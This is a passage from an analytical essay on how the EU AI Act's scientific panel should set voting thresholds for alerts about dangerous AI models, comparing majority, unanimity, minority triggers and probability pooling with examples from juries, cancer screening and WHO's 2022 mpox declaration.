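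On a body of 60, the board's two quotas would match the 31 votes the AI panel needs and the 40 it might have needed under the Commission's draft only if every member attended and voted. The board counts only the members who attend, or only the votes cast, and it can normally vote once two thirds of its members, here 40, are present. If exactly 40 came and all of them voted, 21 could issue a confidential warning and 27 could publish it, whereas the AI panel needs 31 votes even to write to the AI Office in private.

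If too few members attend, the board's chair can call another meeting at which attendance by one third of members is enough for most decisions, though not for publishing a warning. On a body of 60, a confidential warning could then pass with 11 votes.

The comparison is imperfect because the board warns governments and supervisors, not individual companies. A false alarm about one company's model could do that company more damage, even if the alarm stayed private. But using two quotas, as the board does, would address much of the concern about reputations. If the Commission ever allowed the AI panel to publish its alerts, it could keep the threshold for sending an alert at 31 votes and require 40 to publish it.

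### Who could capture the panel

Capture means that a group with its own interests gains control over a public body's decisions. A company might want alerts about its competitors' models, and some campaigners might want alerts about every powerful model. Under the present rule, such a group would need to get 31 sympathetic people onto the EU panel to force an alert. A two-thirds quota would raise that number to 40, which would be a real protection against capture.

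A provider that wants to stop an alert has an easier task, and a higher quota makes it easier still. Members can block an alert without arguing for the model or even voting. Blocking takes 30 members under the present rule, but would take 21 if the quota were 40 and only one under unanimity.

The nine-member example shows how much damage two captured members could do. In the table, the other seven still vote on their own evidence.

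| | Quota of 5 | Quota of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, no capture | 9.9% | 27.0% |
| Dangerous models missed if two members always vote no | 35.3% | 67.1% |
| Safe models flagged, no capture | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Safe models flagged if two members always vote yes | 14.8% | 3.3% |

With a quota of six, two members who always vote to flag do limited harm, but two who never vote to flag can make the panel miss two thirds of dangerous models. A simple majority of all members protects almost equally against both kinds of member, since 31 of the 60 are needed to force an alert and 30 to block one. Raising the quota helps only if people who want unjustified alerts are a greater threat than people who want to prevent justified ones.

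For AI models the reverse seems more likely. A provider could lose a lot from an alert about its own product, so it has a strong reason to win over panel members. The people an alert would protect are spread across the public, and few will have heard of the panel. A competitor would have a motive to encourage alerts, but it would also have to worry that its own models could be flagged next.

### Why juries are unanimous

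Criminal juries are the best-known example of a unanimity rule. In the United States every juror must agree before a court can convict someone of a serious crime, and in 2020 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the last state that still allowed split verdicts. England and Wales have accepted verdicts of ten to two since 1967. The usual justification for these high thresholds is that convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

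Even Blackstone's ratio would not justify unanimity on the panel of nine. If the panel reviewed 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones, and each miss counted as one unit of harm and each false alarm as ten, a quota of five would cause 29.5 units of harm and a quota of six 30.1. Unanimity would cause 96, almost all of it from misses. Unanimity would do better than a quota of eight only if a false alarm were more than about 8,400 times as bad as a miss, although a smaller ratio would be enough if dangerous models were rare.

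This calculation assumes that members vote without influencing each other, which is a little unfair to juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and many juries that begin divided end up agreeing. Requiring unanimity can improve the discussion, because the majority has to answer the last doubter instead of outvoting him. If the American council had needed unanimity, its members would have had to resolve Woodall's objections or give up designating Prudential and MetLife.

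But pressure to agree can produce agreement without persuading anyone. A tired juror may give in, and a unanimous group may all be making the same mistake. A unanimity rule can even make false convictions more likely if jurors vote strategically, based on how the others must be voting. A panel can get much of the benefit of requiring unanimity, with fewer drawbacks, if whoever drafts an alert must answer written dissents before the vote.

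An alert also has very different consequences from a guilty verdict, which can send someone to prison. The American grand jury is a better comparison. It decides whether the evidence is strong enough to charge someone, and a trial with its own safeguards comes afterwards. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, and 12 must vote for a charge. Twelve is a bare majority when all 23 are present, and the number stays the same when some are absent, just as the EU panel's quota stays at 31.

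Deadlock also has different effects. A deadlocked trial jury has not acquitted the defendant, and prosecutors can usually retry the case before new jurors. If alerts required unanimity, a single holdout would leave the AI Office with no warning, and no second panel would take up the question.

Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each of 12 jurors had an independent 99% chance of recognising a guilty defendant, all 12 would do so 89% of the time. Under the same assumptions, all 60 members of a panel would recognise a dangerous model only 55% of the time, so the panel would miss nearly half of all dangerous models. At least 57 of those members would have to agree without seeing the provider's confidential documents, and one member's absence could block the alert.

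## The case for letting a minority raise the alert

A minority trigger lets fewer than half of a panel's members raise an alert, for example one third of them or any single member. The main argument for it is that most members may be unable to recognise a particular danger. The EU panel's members specialise in different hazards, and an expert on cyberattacks may have no useful opinion on biological weapons.

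Suppose three members of the nine-member panel are biologists, and a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Each biologist flags it with probability 0.9. The other six cannot tell it from a safe model, so each flags it with probability 0.2. The panel misses this model 72% of the time with a quota of five, and 8% of the time with a quota of three. The biologists could try to persuade their colleagues, but then the warning depends on how well they argue.

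A mistaken alert is also easier to undo than a missed danger. The panel can withdraw the alert, although it cannot give the company back the weeks it lost. If a company has published a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies. A panel that votes an alert down can still correct its mistake by voting again a month later, unless the harm has already happened.

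The argument about specialists gets weaker when there are very few of them. If six members of a 60-member panel were biologists, the same probabilities would produce about 16 votes on average to flag the dangerous model, which is below the one-third threshold of 20. Letting a majority of the relevant specialists send the alert might be better, but somebody would have to decide who they are, which is hard when the danger is new.

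### One approval or all of them

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if any one of them approves it, while in a "hierarchy" it goes ahead only if all of them do. A polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones.

When this is applied to a panel, the alert is the project. A vote to flag is an approval, a good project is an alert about a dangerous model, and a rule that lets any one member raise the alert is a polyarchy. If the AI model were the project instead, the labels would be reversed. One flag would be a veto, so a model would pass only if every member approved it, as in a hierarchy, and rejecting a good project would be a false alarm instead of a miss.

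If either of two members of the example panel can send an alert, the pair flags 91% of dangerous models and 36% of safe ones. If both must agree, the pair flags 49% of dangerous models and 4% of safe ones. The two rules give different results only when the members disagree, which happens with 42% of dangerous models and 32% of safe ones. If dangerous and safe models are equally common and both errors are equally harmful, a model that splits the vote is slightly more likely to be dangerous than safe, so one flag should be enough. If the errors are equally harmful but fewer than about 43% of models are dangerous, a model that splits the vote is more likely to be safe, and both members should have to agree.

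These figures assume that members vote the same way under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz found that people should be stricter when one approval is enough, because nobody will recheck a project they accept. A panelist who could send an alert alone might therefore want stronger evidence first, in which case a low quota would cause fewer false alarms than the example suggests. But the AI Office rechecks alerts. In the hierarchy Sah and Stiglitz studied, a second bureau rechecks whatever the first accepts, and both set a lower bar. Panelists who count on officials to catch their mistakes may also lower their bar.

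### Why the quota has to be a share

A rule that any three members can send an alert might work on a small panel, but it flags too many safe models as the panel grows. The table shows how many safe models the panel would flag if each member independently flagged 20% of them.

| Members | Any one member | Any three members | One third of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 86.6% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 15 | 96.5% | 60.2% | 16.4% |
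| 30 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 6.1% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.1% |

On a panel of 60, about 12 members will flag a typical safe model, so three votes are almost no evidence of danger. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) proved in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that if the number of votes required stays fixed, a larger committee accepts more proposals, both good and bad. The best number rises with committee size, but by less than one vote for each added member. It rises by about half a vote per added member if members are as likely to accept a bad proposal as to reject a good one.

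A quota set as a share of the panel can also be too low. One third works in the table because only 20% of members flag a typical safe model. If members took "reason to suspect" literally and each flagged 35% of safe models, a panel of 60 with a one-third quota would flag well over half of the safe models.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can take some step alone, the step will happen more often than it should, even if everyone wants the common good. Stop-work authority, which lets any worker on many oil rigs and building sites halt a job that looks unsafe, isn't a good counterexample because those workers are mostly watching different jobs, whereas 60 panelists would be looking at the same model.

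Breast cancer screening provides data on what happens when a single flag is enough. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 mammograms in the southern Netherlands, each read by two radiologists and two radiographers (the staff who take the images). One radiologist alone would have referred 1.24% of the women for further tests and found 63.9% of the cancers. Referring every woman flagged by any of the four readers would have raised those figures to 2.04% and 76.9%. It would have found about 100 more cancers, but also referred roughly 750 more women who did not have cancer.

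False alarms grew more slowly than they would have if the readers had made independent errors, partly because the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of a low quota. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved that a one-vote rule rescues fewer good cases as members' errors become more correlated.

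### A second look

The AI Office reviews each alert, so a false alarm need not cause harm. Suppose the review upholds 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the panel's. With a quota of three, the nine-member panel flags 99.6% of dangerous models and 26.2% of safe ones. After review, 10.4% of dangerous models are unflagged and 2.6% of safe models remain flagged.

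| Votes needed | Dangerous models missed after review | Safe models still flagged after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| 2 of 9 | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| 3 of 9 | 10.4% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 9 | 12.3% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 18.9% | 0.2% |
| 6 of 9 | 34.3% | 0.03% |

Lowering the quota from five votes to three cuts misses by almost half and adds 2.4 percentage points of false alarms. A lower quota is reasonable because the review adds further evidence. A split of three votes for an alert and six against is about eight times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, but the review is nine times as likely to uphold an alert when the model is dangerous. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, a model flagged by three votes and upheld on review is about as likely to be dangerous as safe.

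A simple majority with no review misses 9.9% of dangerous models and flags 2.0% of safe ones, slightly better on both counts than three votes with a review, so the table does not show that it is worth adding a review in order to lower the quota. But the EU panel can't skip the review, because an alert is only a request for the AI Office to act. Since the review will happen anyway, a majority quota means the case against a dangerous model must meet two demanding tests before anyone acts.

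### When the reviewer leans on the panel

All this depends on the reviewer forming her own view. If she read only the evidence that misled the panel, and so upheld half of the false alerts instead of a tenth, 13.1% of safe models would still be flagged after review with a quota of three, compared with 1.0% with a quota of five. If she trusted the panel and upheld every alert, 26.2% would be flagged with a quota of three.

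The official could also rely on the panel in the opposite way. If six of nine experts voted against an alert, she may decide that the six are right. If she upholds every alert that a majority supported and no others, the results are the same as under a simple majority rule, and the minority trigger only adds paperwork.

The AI Office can gather its own evidence by questioning the company or testing the model, but the European Commission's regulation also gives panel members a role after an alert. When the AI Office decides to act on an alert, the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must first check whether the appointment would compromise a member's current work for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require it to check whether that member voted for the alert being tested.

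### How well reviews work in breast screening

Norway's breast screening programme works much like a panel that lets a minority raise the alert and then reviews it. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score it from 1 to 5. If either scores it 2 or higher, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, asking a third radiologist if they can't agree.

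Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 women through this process in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022). In 35,818 cases, only one radiologist raised a flag. After discussion, radiologists dismissed 27,008 of these cases and recalled the other 8,810. Of the recalled women, 697 had cancer, accounting for 23% of all the cancers that the screening found. A rule requiring both radiologists to raise a flag would have missed all 697 at that visit.

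The radiologists also made mistakes in these discussions. Among the women whose single flag they dismissed, 97 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening and another 243 were diagnosed at that screening. Some of those 243 cancers may have developed after the discussions, so it isn't clear how many the radiologists could have caught.

In the Dutch study, radiographers flagged 713 mammograms that radiologists had cleared. Two radiologists then reviewed them and referred 122 women, of whom 36 had cancer. Of the 591 women they did not refer, 28 were later found to have cancer.

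These counts allow an estimate of how often each review upheld true and false flags. The table applies those rates to the nine-member panel, listing misses first and false alarms second.

| Review | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Quota of 3 | Quota of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 90% | 10% | 10.4% / 2.6% | 18.9% / 0.2% |
| Norway, counting only cancers found before the next screening | 88% | 23% | 12.6% / 6.1% | 20.9% / 0.5% |
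| Norway, also counting those found at the next screening | 67% | 23% | 33.1% / 6.1% | 39.4% / 0.5% |
| Southern Netherlands | 56% | 13% | 44.0% / 3.5% | 49.3% / 0.3% |

Panels with the lower quota still miss fewer dangerous models in every row, but the advantage is smaller when reviewers are worse at recognising true alerts. With the Dutch rates, reviewers dismiss so many true alerts that the choice of quota matters much less.

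The Norwegian and Dutch reviewers were often rereading images that they or their colleagues had already judged, so these were not independent second opinions. Reviewers also differ in how strict they are. Dutch reviewers upheld 17% of the disputed flags, and Norwegian reviewers upheld 25%. In a Northern Irish screening unit, meetings recalled 312 of 815 women with disputed mammograms (38%) and detected 40 cancers (Robinson and Johnston, 2024, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*).

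### Minority triggers already in use

On the EU panel, a minority of one third of the members can authorise a request for a company's documents. The rapporteur must explain why she cannot do her task without the material and ask for no more than she needs. The AI Office has two weeks to decide once the request is complete. If it refuses, it must give reasons. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives.

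The panel may ask for documents when preparing an alert, according to the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A minority of 20 can therefore help a rapporteur obtain evidence that might persuade 11 more colleagues. There is no public record of the panel using this power. The AI Office included the panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in its own requests.

The US Supreme Court similarly lets four of its nine justices take up a case, which normally guarantees it a full hearing. A majority still decides the outcome, and the legal scholar Amar (2012) points out in *America's Unwritten Constitution* that five justices can dismiss the case at any time, even if the other four object.

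*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) includes the example of the US Congress, where one fifth of the members present in either house can force a recorded vote. This rule obliges the majority to vote on the record but does not dictate the result. An alert similarly obliges the AI Office to make a decision but leaves the content to officials. Panel members can already raise concerns informally, and in November the AI Office invited them to suggest topics for future work, according to the European Commission. A formal minority alert would add a two-week deadline for an answer.

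The EU could also copy the Supreme Court more closely by letting 20 members send an alert and 31 withdraw it. Members who didn't vote would no longer help to block an alert. But if nothing happened between the two votes, the majority that disagreed at the start would cancel the alert. The Supreme Court's rule is useful because the justices hear the case between the two votes, so the panel would need time to collect new evidence before the second vote.

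### Alarm fatigue and the reviewer's time

Alarm fatigue, the tendency to take alerts less seriously after many false ones, is a bigger problem when a minority can raise the alert than when a majority is needed. If five of every 100 models are dangerous, the nine-member panel would send about 30 alerts per 100 models with a quota of three votes, and 83% of them would be false. With a quota of five, it would send about six. The lower quota would require roughly 55 extra reviews for each additional dangerous model whose alert was upheld on review.

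A tired reviewer could easily cancel out that gain. If the extra work reduced the share of true alerts she upheld from 90% to less than about 81%, the lower quota would catch fewer dangerous models than the majority rule. But when only the three biologists can see the danger, the lower quota would still catch more of these models unless her rate fell below 27%. The argument for a minority trigger is therefore much stronger for specialised dangers than for those that every member can judge.

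Breast screening in Norway shows that reviewers can cope with a very high share of false alarms. Only about 2% of the flags raised by a single radiologist led to a cancer diagnosis at that screening, yet when radiologists discussed the flags, they still recalled most of the women whose cancers appeared before the next screening. But those radiologists typically read about 3,000 mammograms a year and follow a fixed routine. An inquiry into an AI model takes much longer and has no comparable routine.

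But there are far fewer AI models than mammograms. If 30 companies each released one new model a year, the example panel would send about nine alerts a year with a quota of three and about two with a quota of five. Nine alerts, each requiring an inquiry within two weeks, would burden a small team but probably wouldn't make officials stop reading them. The AI Office could also close the weakest alerts quickly.

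### A determined faction

Under a one-third quota, a group that wanted to send unjustified alerts would need 20 members of the EU panel instead of 31. Suppose two members of the nine-member panel in the example always vote to flag. With a quota of three, they need only one more vote from the other seven, and the panel flags 79% of safe models. A review as good as the one assumed above would reduce this to 7.9%, but officials would have to examine nearly every model on the market. With a quota of five and the same two members, the panel would flag 14.8% of safe models before review.

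The lower quota protects much better against members who always vote no. Two such members raise the miss rate to only 2.9% before review, compared with 35.3% under the majority rule. Companies probably have the stronger motive to influence the panel, so this protection may well matter more than protection against alarmists.

The AI Office could limit the damage from a persistent faction by refusing to reopen a closed alert without new evidence. But companies update their models often, and a faction could present each update as a reason to try again.

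## The case for combining probabilities instead of counting votes

Under any quota, a panelist who is nearly certain that a model is dangerous has the same vote as one who barely suspects it, and the best judge has the same vote as the worst. An alert by itself also does not show how the panel split. A panel could avoid these problems by asking each member how likely the model is to be dangerous and combining the answers.

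Suppose each member of the nine-member panel votes to flag a model if she thinks it is more likely than not to be dangerous. The table shows panel members' views of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | four say 95%, five say 40% | five say 55%, four say 5% |
| Votes to flag | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average probability | 64% | 33% |
| Average of log-odds (explained below) | 75% | 23% |

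A majority vote flags model B but not model A, although the panel on average thinks A is about twice as likely to be dangerous. If members took "reason to suspect" literally, they would vote to flag at a probability below one half, and the panel would then flag A. But whatever cut-off members use, a majority vote can still flag the model that the panel on average thinks is less likely to be dangerous and miss the other.

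### Two kinds of average

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that the average forecast never gets a worse Brier score than the forecasters get on average. This holds whatever evidence the panel members have. The Brier score, which forecasters often use, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two members say 30% and 80% and the model proves dangerous, their scores are 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.265. Their average forecast of 55% scores 0.20.

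The other common method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the log-odds are −0.85 and 1.39. Their average is 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 57%.

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to members who are close to certain and less to those who are unsure. Suppose four forecasters say 95% and a fifth, who knows nothing, says 50%. The fifth lowers the average probability by about nine percentage points but the log-odds average by only about four, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. This is useful on a panel where most members are not specialists in the hazard they are assessing.

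*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the correct way to combine two reports depends on where their numbers come from. Averaging probabilities is right when each report describes a different case and nobody knows which case applies. For example, one panelist might assume that the company will release the model with safeguards, and another that it will not. Averaging log-odds is right when both reports rest on the same evidence. If the two panelists started from even odds and saw independent evidence, the panel should multiply their odds, which turns 30% and 80% into 63%.

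All three answers (55%, 57% and 63%) are above 50%, so a panel that uses 50% as its cut-off would send an alert under each. The choice among them matters more if the cut-off is different or if officials see the number itself.

### Pushing the average away from one half

Forecasters often "extremize" an average, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains why with an example of two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody picks one of the coins at random and flips it. Two forecasters each see a flip land heads, and each correctly says there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, it has come up heads twice, and the answer is 4/5. The two forecasts are the same in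 both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

A standard formula turns an average *p* into

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *a* sets the strength of the push. In the coin example, *a* = 1 leaves the forecast at 2/3, which is right for a shared flip, and *a* = 2 gives 4/5, which is right for separate flips.

Whether members share evidence matters more as the panel grows. If all nine panelists say 70% after reading the same test report, the panel's answer should be 70%. If each started from even odds and reached 70% by running an independent test, it should be 99.95%. Satopää and colleagues advise extremizing more when forecasters are numerous, expert and diverse, and less when they work together and share sources. This is a reason for the EU panel to extremize less whenever most members rely on what one rapporteur tells them.

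The standard formula can also push the panel's average in the wrong direction when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and two members who know this each raise their estimate to 30% after independent tests. Each test has multiplied the odds of danger by about eight, so together they justify a probability of 78%. But because 30% is below one half, the formula with *a* = 2 lowers the members' average to 16%. A panel looking for rare dangers should instead push its average away from the base rate. Tammet and colleagues give a prior correction for multiplied odds that does this.

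### Weighting votes by accuracy

A panel could keep yes-or-no votes but give more weight to better judges. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. If members make independent errors, the two answers are equally likely at the start, and both mistakes are equally bad, then each member's vote should be weighted by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the member is right. A member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses at random gets zero.

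*On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives the example of two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than letting one of the 90% members decide alone. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. When the two more accurate members agree, they outweigh the other three. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the other three decide, which is better than tossing a coin.

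The formula gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time, so the panel would count that person's vote for the opposite side. No public body could do that to a member it had appointed. Romaniega Sancho avoids the problem by never letting a weight fall below one. The weights are also sensitive to small differences in accuracy among the best members. Someone who is right 99% of the time should have more than 1.5 times the weight of someone who is right 95% of the time, but it would take a hundred or more scored judgments to tell them apart.

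### What the margin shows

Even if all members are equally able, the size of the majority is evidence of how likely it is to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that with 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after a vote of 8 to 6. In that vote, six votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining two make the odds about 5.4 to 1 that the majority is right. After a vote of 10 to 4, the majority would be right 99.4% of the time.

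Under these assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the two sides' vote counts. A vote of 31 to 29 on a panel of 60 is no better evidence than 8 to 6 on a panel of 14, or 2 to 0 on a panel of two.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the nine-member panel, whose members flag 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. It assumes that 5% of models are dangerous.

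| Votes to flag | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0.6% |
| 4 of 9 | 5.5% |
| 5 of 9 | 35% |
| 6 of 9 | 84% |
| 7 of 9 | 98% |
| 9 of 9 | over 99.9% |

An official who hears only that a majority voted for an alert cannot tell whether the chance of danger is 35% or close to 100%. However, the high figures depend on members making errors independently, and Sasahara and colleagues note that members who make similar mistakes can agree unanimously and still be wrong.

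### How well pooling has worked

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a US-government-funded tournament for forecasting world politics. The project first combined forecasts using simple means and medians and later gave some forecasts more weight, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The project also found that people who discussed questions in teams of roughly 10 to 15 were more accurate than people who worked alone, in each of four years. A panel can therefore pool its members' probabilities and still let them talk to each other.

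*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed 694,442 of the project's forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 questions. One method averaged recent forecasts, giving more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often, and then extremized the result with *a* = 1.5. It scored 0.985, beating the more elaborate statistical models in the comparison. The score is the chance that a method ranks a case where the event happened above one where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

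That is an impressive score, but the comparison did not include a majority vote. It also can't show that extremizing helped. Extremizing every average by the same formula leaves their order unchanged, so the score would have been 0.985 without it. Two 2014 studies cited by Tammet and colleagues are better evidence, because extremizing improved tournament scores in them.

The best-known way of weighting experts by performance is Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know. In one study of food poisoning, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. She gets a high score if her ranges are narrow and contain the right answer about 90% of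 the time. Her weight depends on this score, and experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 such questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, but the weighted answers were slightly less well calibrated.

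Cooke and his colleagues tested his method with his own scoring rule, and other results are less favourable. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 62% of cases in a World Health Organization (WHO) project on contaminated food. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found that the method usually puts almost all the weight on one or two experts. In simulations, the standard version did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. A version without the cut-off, which spread the weight over about three or four of eight experts, reduced the error score by 13% to 19%.

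Calleo also found that 75.1% of 453 real experts had calibration scores so low that a well-calibrated expert would score that low less than 5% of the time. Some of them may have been unlucky, because the test questions are often related. If a study asks about terrorism in eight regions in the same year, one worldwide surge can make a good expert wrong about all eight. In three studies with related questions like these, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

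These studies mostly concern quantities, whereas an alert depends on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Quantities would matter if an alert also estimated how many people a model could harm. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) warns against averaging experts' single best guesses at such numbers, because a few guesses are wildly wrong and adding experts makes the average worse. Cooke recommends combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty instead.

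Weights may be most useful for keeping out bad judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to panels of language models. Majority voting and equal averaging did well when every model was strong but were fragile when some were unreliable. An appointed panel of scientists would probably have few members who are unreliable on everything but many who are unreliable outside their own field, so each member's weight would have to differ by hazard.

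### The mpox emergency of July 2022

In July 2022, WHO declared the spread of mpox, then called monkeypox, a "public health emergency of international concern" after its committee of outside experts split in a way that would not have led to a declaration under majority rule. The committee only advises on such declarations, and the decision belonged to WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus.

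When the committee first met in June, 11 members opposed a declaration and three supported one. On 21 July, nine opposed it and six supported it. Tedros gave both counts at a press conference on 23 July, the day he declared the emergency (WHO, 2022). He said the committee had not formally voted but had asked each member for their position. He called nine to six "very, very close" and described himself as a tie-breaker. His head of emergencies, Mike Ryan, argued that Tedros was not overruling the committee, because it had failed to reach a consensus.

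Tedros cited the rise in reported cases in a month from 3,040 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75 countries and territories. He also said the virus was spreading in new ways that scientists did not understand well, and he judged that the outbreak met the legal criteria for an emergency. WHO rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe.

The committee's report, which WHO (2022) also published, gives both sides' reasons but not the vote count. Opponents of a declaration thought the disease was rarely severe, saw early signs that cases were levelling off in some countries, and believed measures aimed at men who have sex with men could still stop the outbreak. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. Supporters thought there were more cases than reported and that a declaration would bring in money and political commitment.

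The nine and the six disagreed about two things, how dangerous the outbreak was and whether an alarm would help. A member could have thought the outbreak very serious and still opposed a declaration because of stigma. Counting votes mixes these judgments together. If members had given a probability that the outbreak would spread widely, Tedros could have weighed the harm from stigma separately. Similarly, the AI Office decides what to do about an alert and needs the panel mainly to judge the danger.

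The counts were still useful because they showed that support had risen in four weeks from 21% to 40% of those who gave a view. A majority rule would have hidden that change. On the EU panel, 40% would be 24 votes, seven fewer than an alert requires. The case does not prove that the six were right, because the declaration led to recommendations that may have changed the course of the outbreak.

### Few past cases, false reports and unclear triggers

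The biggest obstacle to weighting AI experts by past accuracy is the lack of a record to score them on. Few models have caused the kinds of harm the panel worries about, and when an alert leads to a fix, no one learns whether the model would have caused harm without it. The panel could score members on questions that resolve quickly, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test next month. But members who predict test results well may not be good at foreseeing a rare disaster.

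One method that needs no track record asks each member to predict the others' average forecast. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* describes a rule that gives people more weight the further their own forecast is from that prediction, on the theory that they know something others don't. Suppose three biologists on the panel of nine say 90% and expect the average to be 30%, while the other six say 20% and expect it to be 25%. The plain average is 43%, but the weighted average is 80%. However, a crank who knows that everyone disagrees with him gets as much weight as a biologist does.

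A dishonest member can also exaggerate a stated probability, whereas a vote limits her influence. Suppose eight members say 70% and a ninth, who wants to protect the company, says 0.1%. The average probability falls to 62%, and the log-odds average falls to 50%. Under the convention in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a single report of exactly 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, unless another member reports exactly 100%. The panel could treat every report below 5% as 5% and every report above 95% as 95%, which would keep the log-odds average at 60% in this example.

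The panel could also use the median, the middle of the nine reports, which stays at 70% whatever the ninth member says. Medians did better than means in the tournament data that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined. But sending an alert whenever the median exceeds some cut-off is the same as taking a simple majority vote, because the median exceeds the cut-off exactly when at least five of the nine members do. This again ignores how sure each member is. If a panel wants to use members' confidence, it has to accept that exaggerated reports can have some effect on the result.

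The remaining objection is legal. People could dispute the formula behind an average of 30.2%, whereas anyone can check whether 31 people voted for an alert. Members would also need to know exactly what event they were assigning a probability to. The AI Act's phrase "poses concrete identifiable risk" works poorly here because a model can pose a risk and never cause harm. Somebody would have to replace it with a question that has an answer, such as whether a proper evaluation would find that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

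The regulation does not let the panel replace the vote, but the panel can add procedures. It could ask members for probabilities before they vote and send the results with the alert.

### Graded alerts and published vote splits

A graded alert has more than one level, so a panel that is unsure can send a milder alert than a full warning. The nine-member panel might send a "notice" if its average probability of danger is above 20% and a "warning" if it is above 50%. In the example that opened this section, model A would get a warning and model B a notice. The AI Office might question the company after a notice and run its own tests on the model after a warning.

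The grades could also depend on votes, for instance 31 for a notice and 40 for a warning. This would fit the present regulation, which sets a minimum of 31 votes. A grade for fewer votes could only be informal advice unless the law changed.

The lower grade is more valuable when experts are divided. At the mpox press conference, Tedros said the process for declaring emergencies needed improvement. WHO's member states later added a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing one, which would not have helped a committee split nine to six over the lower level. But members may settle on a mild grade to avoid an argument, and officials may treat it as permission to wait.

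Giving the AI Office the vote count and both sides' reasons is simpler, because nobody has to agree on a formula or a new legal category. But this would help with alerts that fall short only if the panel also reported failed votes. If officials learned that 28 members, including nearly all the biologists, had voted for a failed alert, they could start asking questions on their own authority.

Publishing the vote split is riskier than sending it only to officials. A company could cite a 31 to 29 vote to dismiss an alert, and members might worry about how their votes would look, though US drug regulators' advisory committees do vote in public. A private record would avoid both problems. If the secretariat also recorded each member's probability estimate and compared it with what testers later found, the panel would over time gather the data it needs to weight members by their past accuracy.

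## How the costs of error and the share of dangerous models set the quota

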